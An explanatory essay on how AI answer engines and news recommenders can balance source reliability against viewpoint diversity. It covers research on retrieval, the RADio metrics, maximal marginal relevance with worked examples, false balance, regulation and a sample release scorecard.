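A second account can also make a fact easier for a model to find. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four small language models about invented events, so the models could answer only from the documents they received. Every document contained enough to answer the question. Llama 3.1 8B got 73% of the questions right with one document and 88% with five documents of different kinds, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. With five copies of one document it got 72%, and five paraphrases did no better. Variety improved all four models' scores by 11 to 24 percentage points. None of the documents was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety helps a model reject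 errors.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that wider sourcing also improves the credibility of the sites that AI search engines cite, but they compared only six engines, which differ in many other ways.

### When they clash

Reliability and diversity conflict when the only way to add variety is to add a less reliable outlet. Suppose two independent newsrooms, each right 80% of the time, report that a minister signed a contract, and a partisan website that is right 60% of the time says she didn't. If both versions were equally likely beforehand, the newsrooms' reports make the odds 16 to 1 that she signed. The website's denial lowers them to about 11 to 1, a probability of 91%.

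That is a small and reasonable adjustment. But if the answer gives each version one sentence, many readers will think the question is open. The harm depends more on how much space the answer gives the website than on whether the engine reads it.

A designer could exclude the website by setting a minimum reliability score, but this can have political side effects. On Lin and colleagues' combined scale, a minimum of 0.6 would exclude both Fox News and MSNBC, which millions of Americans watch.

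### What diversity is for

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), Natali Helberger, a media law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, draws on different theories of democracy to set out the main purposes that variety can serve when software chooses articles for readers. The table applies these purposes to an answer engine that someone asks whether their city should close its centre to cars.

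| Theory | Purpose of diversity | What the answer would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | People choose for themselves what to read | Whatever the reader wants to know, at the depth they prefer |
| Participatory | People learn what they need to take part in public life | The main parties' views in proportion to their support, with background |
| Deliberative | People weigh opposing arguments | The best arguments on each side, with equal space and a calm tone |
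| Critical | People hear voices that the media usually ignore | More from groups such as disabled residents or night-shift workers |

Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard". An engine that does well by the liberal standard could do badly by the deliberative one, because it may never show readers an argument they dislike. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* objects that this field draws too narrowly on liberal and deliberative theories and neglects agonism. Liberal and deliberative theories look for rational ways to resolve disagreement. On an agonistic view, an answer about cars shouldn't end with a compromise if the two sides remain opposed.

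Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, turned these ideas into five measures for news recommenders:

- **Calibration** compares the topics and difficulty of the recommended articles with what the reader has read before.
- **Fragmentation** compares the news events that different readers see.
- **Activation** compares how emotional the recommended articles are with the articles available.
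- **Representation** compares the viewpoints in the recommendations with those in the available articles.
- **Alternative voices** compares the share of minority voices in the two.

Each measure runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Whether a high score is good depends on the type of recommender. A liberal one should have high fragmentation, since people's interests differ, while participatory and deliberative ones should have low fragmentation.

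Suppose 75% of the views in the available articles favour closing the city centre and 25% oppose it. An answer with the same proportions has a representation score of 0, as a participatory editor would want. An equal split, the deliberative ideal, scores 0.22. An answer that gives only the supporters' view scores 0.37, and one that reverses the proportions, as a critical editor might, scores 0.43. The last two scores are close although the answers are nearly opposites, so an auditor has to report both the score and which views gained space.

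RADio also gives more weight to items near the top of a list, with the second counting half as much as the first. If an auditor applied this weighting to sentences, an answer with one sentence for each side would count as 67% to 33% in favour of the side it mentioned first.

### A re-ranking formula

Retrieval software usually treats diversity as difference between texts, which is much simpler than any of Helberger's purposes. The best-known method is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein published in 1998. It picks documents one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of:

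λ × score − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any document already picked

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the formula ranks by score alone.

Suppose an engine has four reports on a council decision and room for three.

| Report | Score | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the original report | 0.90 | | | |
| B, a rewrite of A | 0.88 | 0.95 | | |
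| C, by a local reporter | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | |
| D, from another newsroom | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Ranking by score alone picks A, B and C. With λ at 0.7, the formula starts with A, which has the highest score, and then compares the rest.

| Report | Value for second place | Value for third place |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.331 | 0.331 |
| C | 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.405 | Already picked |
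| D | 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.340 | 0.340 |

The formula picks A, C and D, which lowers the mean score from 0.843 to 0.783. This drop overstates the loss, because B's score mostly counts A's reporting a second time.

D beats B by only 0.009. The formula would pick B if λ were above about 0.71, so a tiny change in λ decides whether readers get a third newsroom. The formula also rewards any kind of difference. Suppose a conspiracy site publishes a report with a score of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.10 to each of the others. Its value would be 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.39, and it would take D's place.

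An engine that merged B into A before ranking would pick A, C and D by score alone. Merging removes the rewrite without favoring unusual documents.

### What the formula does to accuracy

*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo et al., 2026) tested the formula on questions that each needed two documents to answer. When the document pool contained few copies, setting λ at 0.7 cut the share of correct answers from 50.8% to 47.6%, because it replaced useful documents with less relevant ones.

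The researchers then added near-copies to the pool. Ranking by score filled the top places with repeats, and at the heaviest level of copying it found 53% of the needed documents, compared with 75% for the formula. The formula began to help when the added copies were between 5% and 10% of the pool. Half of the copies came from documents that held the answer, which makes this a harsher test than ordinary duplication. The formula's gains were mostly smaller when the copying came from splitting documents into overlapping passages, as many real systems do.

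Brouillette and colleagues therefore recommend using the formula only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question needs. They count distinct documents with the Vendi score, which resembles the effective number of sources but uses the similarity between texts instead of shares of citations. The score for A, B and C is 1.9, so the formula would be used for a question that needed two accounts but not for a question that needed only one. This rule captured 91% of the gain possible for software that knew in advance how much copying there was.

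None of the tests used news, but news searches return many copies of the same report, so the formula would probably help more often there than in the researchers' pools, which had fewer duplicates. It would not help with a question that one good report can answer.

### Floors and targets

A designer can instead combine a reliability floor, which is a minimum score for any source the engine uses, with a diversity target, such as three originating newsrooms. The engine then picks the highest-scoring set of sources that meets both. In the example, a floor of 0.65 excludes the conspiracy site however different it is. A target of three newsrooms then gives A, C and D, while a target of two gives A, B and C.

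This is easier to explain to a publisher, and easier for outsiders to check, than a λ of 0.7. It also separates two decisions that the formula combines, so novelty can't make up for poor reliability.

The main drawback of a reliability floor is that a small difference in score can exclude an outlet completely. An outlet at 0.64 is excluded while one at 0.66 can appear anywhere, although raters often disagree by more than 0.02. The designer could soften this by letting outlets just below the floor support a claim that a stronger source also makes. Outlets with no score need a separate route to inclusion. If too few sources pass, the engine should relax the diversity target and keep the floor.

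Software can hit diversity targets fairly precisely. *D-RDW* (2025) tested a news recommender that samples articles to match a chosen mix of, for example, political parties and emotional tone. The recommender achieved the best results on nearly all the RADio diversity measures. The evidence for its accuracy is weaker. The paper acknowledges that accuracy scores below 0.6, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, are poor, but notes that readers' choices of news are hard to predict.

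### Spreading sources over many answers

A short answer can't cite every good newsroom, but an engine can spread its citations among them over thousands of answers. Suppose four newspapers have equally good reports and the engine uses two per answer. If it always sorts them the same way, the same two appear every time, whereas choosing at random would put each newspaper in about half of the answers.

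In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2024) tested 12 systems on seven tasks, drawing documents at random but giving better ones a higher chance. More randomness tended to reduce answer quality, but the loss was usually modest, and some randomised systems did better than fixed ranking. The models also spread their citations more evenly. Kim and Diaz rated documents by whether they helped the model complete the task, which isn't the same as whether a news report is reliable.

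Choosing sources at random is a good way to share readers and payments among newsrooms, but a poor way to balance viewpoints. An engine could give half its readers only the government's case and the other half only the opposition's, and its coverage would still look balanced overall. It should therefore rotate only among interchangeable sources, and cover the main positions within each answer.

### What readers get from variety

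AI answers don't necessarily narrow what people read about. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, ran an experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post in October and November 2024. The newspaper's website randomly showed some of them an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the normal search results. The effective number of topics per reader rose from 4.58 to 5.55. These readers also got 69% more information on the most widely read topics, so what they read was more varied and also had more in common.

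The result depends on counting every displayed answer as read. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, individuals' reading was no more varied than before. Every article also came from one newspaper, so the experiment can't show what happens to the variety of outlets people read. The researchers didn't measure the accuracy of the answers.

Other experiments suggest that an answer's balance matters to readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that such summaries can affect people's opinions. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) put a balanced text about data privacy through about a hundred rounds of AI rewriting. Readers' average rating of whether it presented several perspectives fairly fell from 5.90 to 4.85, although their views on whether the issue had a correct answer didn't change. No news story goes through that many rewrites,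 but an engine that summarises an AI-written summary could also lose some balance.

We know less about whether readers notice differences in sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the same question could produce very different sets of sources, but it didn't test how users reacted.

### False balance

False balance means presenting an established finding and a fringe view that rejects it as about equally credible. Giving both sides equal space is fair in a dispute about values, but it misleads readers when the dispute is about a fact and the evidence clearly favours one side.

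Many questions involve disagreement about both facts and values. Measurements can show whether closing a city centre to cars makes the air cleaner, but not whether cleaner air is worth longer journeys. An answer engine should weigh the evidence on air quality and report the main positions on the trade-off.

One objection is that somebody has to decide what is established. Experts have sometimes been wrong, and reliability raters may share a bias. An engine can partly address this by describing how strong the evidence is and who disputes it. For example, if a minister rejects air quality measurements, that is news, and the answer can report it next to the measurements.

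Treating facts and opinions differently eases the conflict between reliability and diversity. The reliability floor should apply to the sources an engine uses for facts, but it needn't limit whose opinions the engine reports. A reliable newspaper can describe the views of a fringe party, and a partisan website is a good source for its own editorial line.

Models may be more prone to one-sided answers than to false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that three open models did not retreat from scientific consensus when a user expressed doubt. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models argued selectively on matters of opinion, often disregarding opposing views, and gave balanced reasoning in at most 11% of cases. The prompts asked for a yes or no, which encourages one-sided answers. Even so, the models often gave balanced answers on abortion and LGBT rights, probably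 because their developers had trained them to be careful on those topics.

### Who should set the weights

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) argues that no theory of democracy is inherently better than the others and that media companies should choose one to suit their mission. This works well for a newspaper, whose readers know roughly what it stands for and can buy another. Choosing one theory is harder for an answer engine with users of every political view in dozens of countries.

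If nobody chooses a balance between reliability and diversity, the engineers who tune the product will set one by accident. They will probably tune it to user ratings, which Yang's data showed don't reward better sources.

Users could set the weights themselves, as the liberal theory suggests. But *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) cites research finding that people with strong views on a debated topic engage less with opposing ones, so those who might gain most from variety would probably turn it off. A sensible compromise is for the company to set the floor and a default that covers the main positions, and let users adjust the rest, such as how many local or foreign outlets they see. The company should publish these settings and record each change. Helberger similarly says that users of deliberative recommenders shouldn't assume they are getting a full overview when they aren't.

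### Can a state require diversity?

Some governments are interested in building diversity into algorithms. Indonesia already asks platforms to make best efforts to design news algorithms in line with diversity, and the Government of Canada's *Diversity by design* describes building public values into algorithms as increasingly vital for digital democracies.

There is a reasonable case for it, since governments already review media mergers and a few answer engines could become more influential than any newspaper.

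The case against regulation is stronger when a law would dictate the content of answers. A legislature would have to make a political choice between proportional, equal and reversed representation. Ministers could decide that their own supporters deserved more space, and a badly drafted law could require false balance. The US Federal Trade Commission's dispute with NewsGuard shows how political such judgements can become.

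A state can achieve much of the benefit without dictating content. It can require companies to publish their floors, targets and test results, and to follow the rules they publish. It can also help outsiders check them. A workshop report, *Diversity in News Recommender Systems*, recommends a legal safe harbour for academics who study industry data. Requiring particular diversity outcomes is easier to justify for a service that the government commissions, as long as an independent body sets them.

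### A scorecard for one release

Before releasing a new version of its engine, a company can report accuracy, credit and diversity on one page. The figures in this example are invented.

| Area | Measure | Threshold | Last release | New release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answers with at least one false claim | At most 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Accuracy | Citation precision | At least 90% | 92% | 93% |
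| Credit | Citation recall | At least 85% | 87% | 88% |
| Credit | Answers using exclusive reports that name the originating newsroom | At least 80% | 82% | 74% |
| Diversity | Originating newsrooms per answer on disputed or developing stories | At least 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Diversity | Amplification by owner, against traffic | At most 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Diversity | Main positions covered on questions of values | At least 80% | 85% | 84% |
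| Diversity | Answers that give false balance on 200 settled questions | At most 2 | 1 | 1 |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and the company should set them before it sees the results. The 10% limit on answers with a false claim is demanding but possible, since the most accurate model in NewsBench met it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds for RADio, but a company that has chosen a theory of democracy can set its own. Vrijenhoek's *RADio-* provides simplified code for calculating the measures.

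The company shouldn't average the lines into one score, because a gain in diversity could then hide a rise in false claims. Each area needs its own response.

If accuracy falls below its threshold, the company should stop the release. If the new version also cites more outlets, weaker sources are the most likely cause, and the company can test this by running the same questions with the old source selection. It may be able to keep the wider range of outlets for the types of question where accuracy did not fall.

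If credit falls, as it does here, the company should delay the release until it finds out why. If each release's figure comes from 400 answers, the eight-point fall is larger than the uncertainty of about six points, so it is probably real. The new version may write shorter answers and leave out newsrooms' names to save space. Software could put the names back, but it might attach them to the wrong sentences, so the company would have to run the whole scorecard again.

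If diversity falls, the company should first check whether a large publisher has blocked its crawler or ended a licence. It should then look at how the software merges copies and ranks sources. A small fall needn't delay a more accurate release, as long as the company publishes the result and sets a date for correcting the fall. The company should never lower the reliability floor to meet the diversity target.
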